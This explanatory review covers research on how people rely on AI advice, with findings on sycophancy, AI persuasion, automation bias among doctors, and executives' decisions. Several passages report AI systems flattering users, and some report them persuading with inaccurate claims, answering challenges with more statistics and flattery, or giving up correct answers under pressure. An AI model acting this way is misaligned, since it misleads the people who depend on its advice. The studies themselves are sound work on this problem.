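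Earlier research found that people can rely on algorithms too little or too much. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation.

People who take advice usually still give some weight to their own first view. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people make forecasts for an imaginary city, with recommendations from two AI systems. The participants gave their own estimates about a third of the weight.

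Their model also suggests that an AI advisor could lead an executive's other advisors to distort their advice. Suppose a strategy chief wants the chief executive to settle on 100 and expects her to average his figure with an AI's estimate of 120. He can say 80 to bring the average to 100, but if she never consults the AI, she may act on 80. In the experiment, such distorted advice reduced the average error but did not eliminate it.

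### Trust when nobody reveals the right answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad advisor. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend, so that it was always right, always wrong or right half the time.

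When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that was always right. Participants trusted the assistants a lot at first and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

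The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, students got 47 percent right, about the same as guessing, so it was reasonable for participants to want help. An executive who knows little about CDOs has a similar reason to want it.

In another experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83 percent of the time and human advisors 65 percent. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

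### Flattery, trust and actual choices

An assistant that disagrees more can be more accurate and less popular. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then challenged its answers to factual questions. When challenged, the model was right 81.9 percent of the time if told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6 percent with no special instructions, and 8.7 percent if told to agree and validate.

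Next, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version of the model, and 198 others each used one for feedback on their writing. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version. An executive who chose the model she most liked using might therefore choose a less accurate one. However, the researchers found no significant difference in how often participants changed their opinions or in the quality of their final writing.

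Evidence of harm is clearer in personal disputes. In a live experiment with 800 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became more certain they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more willing to use the AI again. The experiment measured stated intentions and compared the sycophantic AI with a less agreeable one, not with having no AI.

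In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared people's opinions of an advisor with how they divided money. Some of the 572 participants acted as advisors. The others talked to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody, then decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity.

Participants found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. It endorsed their plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

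The AI's recommendations also changed with the setting. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the human advisors' £35.90. A firm that tests an AI advisor with isolated questions may therefore learn little about what it will recommend to an executive who has already revealed her preference.

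The largest of these studies of sycophancy found that AI advice made people less extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI.

The AI was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. It probably did so because even a flattering answer contained some facts or objections that participants had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom predicted that the gap would widen.

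The AI narrowed the gap less when Conlon and Schwardmann told it to be more agreeable. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. That is compatible with Naveed and Fain's results if ordinary models already flatter people about as much as people like. Executives may respond differently, because these participants had no plan of their own to defend and no subordinates waiting for them to approve it.

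### An AI that tries to persuade

The AI in the donation study was told to give advice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instead told AI systems to change people's minds and compared them with skilled humans competing for cash prizes of up to £1,000. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

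| Persuader | Average shift toward the persuader's position, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

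The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when an advisor was making things up. An executive who feels well informed after a long exchange with an AI may have the same difficulty.

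Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for a business decision, since an executive may sign a contract the same afternoon they get the advice.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical experiments resemble executive decisions more closely because the participants are trained professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct in order to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

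| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the results measure trust in a supposed AI rather than the performance of a real one.

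Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. If the errors affected only the scores on those three cases, those scores were about 23 points lower.

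Citations can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors dermatology questions, first without help and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The researchers then looked at cases in which a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one did. Some doctors may have thought a source supported the answer because they already found the answer convincing, so the citations did not necessarily cause every change of mind. Still, an executive who checks only that a memo has relevant footnotes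 could make the same mistake.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above 25 percent, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the pathologist, so the low rate doesn't show that pathologists are harder to mislead than dermatology doctors, who gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The pathologists switched to the AI's answer only 67 times, and 38 of those switches were for the worse.

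Warnings about particular answers may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy record and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings from three other LLMs. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other. The traffic light would be less useful if all the models made the same error.

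### Managers, consultants and surveys

In the experiment closest to an executive's work, more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then revised their forecasts after either consulting ChatGPT or talking with their peers. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described the experiment in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and made worse forecasts than those who talked with peers. But the experiment covered only one share over one month, and a sharp rise in the price would have made the optimistic forecasts more accurate.

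BCG, a consulting firm, ran an earlier experiment with GPT-4, now an old model. On a business problem that the model handled badly, people who used it did 23 percent worse than those who didn't. McGlauflin (2023) reports that a 30-minute training session on the tool and its limitations made the decline worse because people became overconfident.

Questioning the AI may not expose its mistakes. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 BCG consultants asked GPT-4 which of a company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they challenged its recommendation, it kept its conclusion and produced more statistics, then apologies and flattery. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a newer model often abandoned correct answers under pressure. An executive therefore can't judge an answer by whether the AI sticks to it.

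Surveys suggest that many executives are willing to defer to AI. In a survey that the software company SAP commissioned and published in 2025, 44 percent of senior executives at large American companies said they would override a decision they had already planned because of AI insights. SAP sells AI products and had an interest in this result. The executives were also only reporting what they would do, and the donation study shows that people's opinion of an advisor can differ greatly from its effect on their choices.

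### From experiments to the boardroom

None of these studies followed real boards or chief executives over time as they made expensive decisions for which they were responsible. Those conditions could either increase or reduce reliance on the advice.

| Condition | Why reliance might fall | Why it might rise |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | The executive has good reason to pay for independent checks | A deadline may leave no time for them |
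| Responsibility for the result | She expects blame if the advice is wrong | She can use the advice as cover |
| Long use of the same system | She learns where it makes mistakes | Success on routine questions builds trust before a hard one |
| Discussion with colleagues | Someone may know a fact the AI missed | Colleagues who used the same AI may all agree |

Slow feedback is the condition with the most direct evidence, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that it makes misplaced trust more likely. Executives soon learn whether a quarterly sales forecast was right, but they rarely find out as quickly about acquisitions or new lines of business.

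A firm could start to measure its own reliance on AI by having executives write down an estimate before they consult it, then recording the advice, the final decision and the result. For sales forecasts, these records would show within a few years whether executives gave the advice too much weight. The records would also show how often executives consulted the AI before forming their own view. In those cases there is no first estimate, so the weight they gave the advice can't be calculated.
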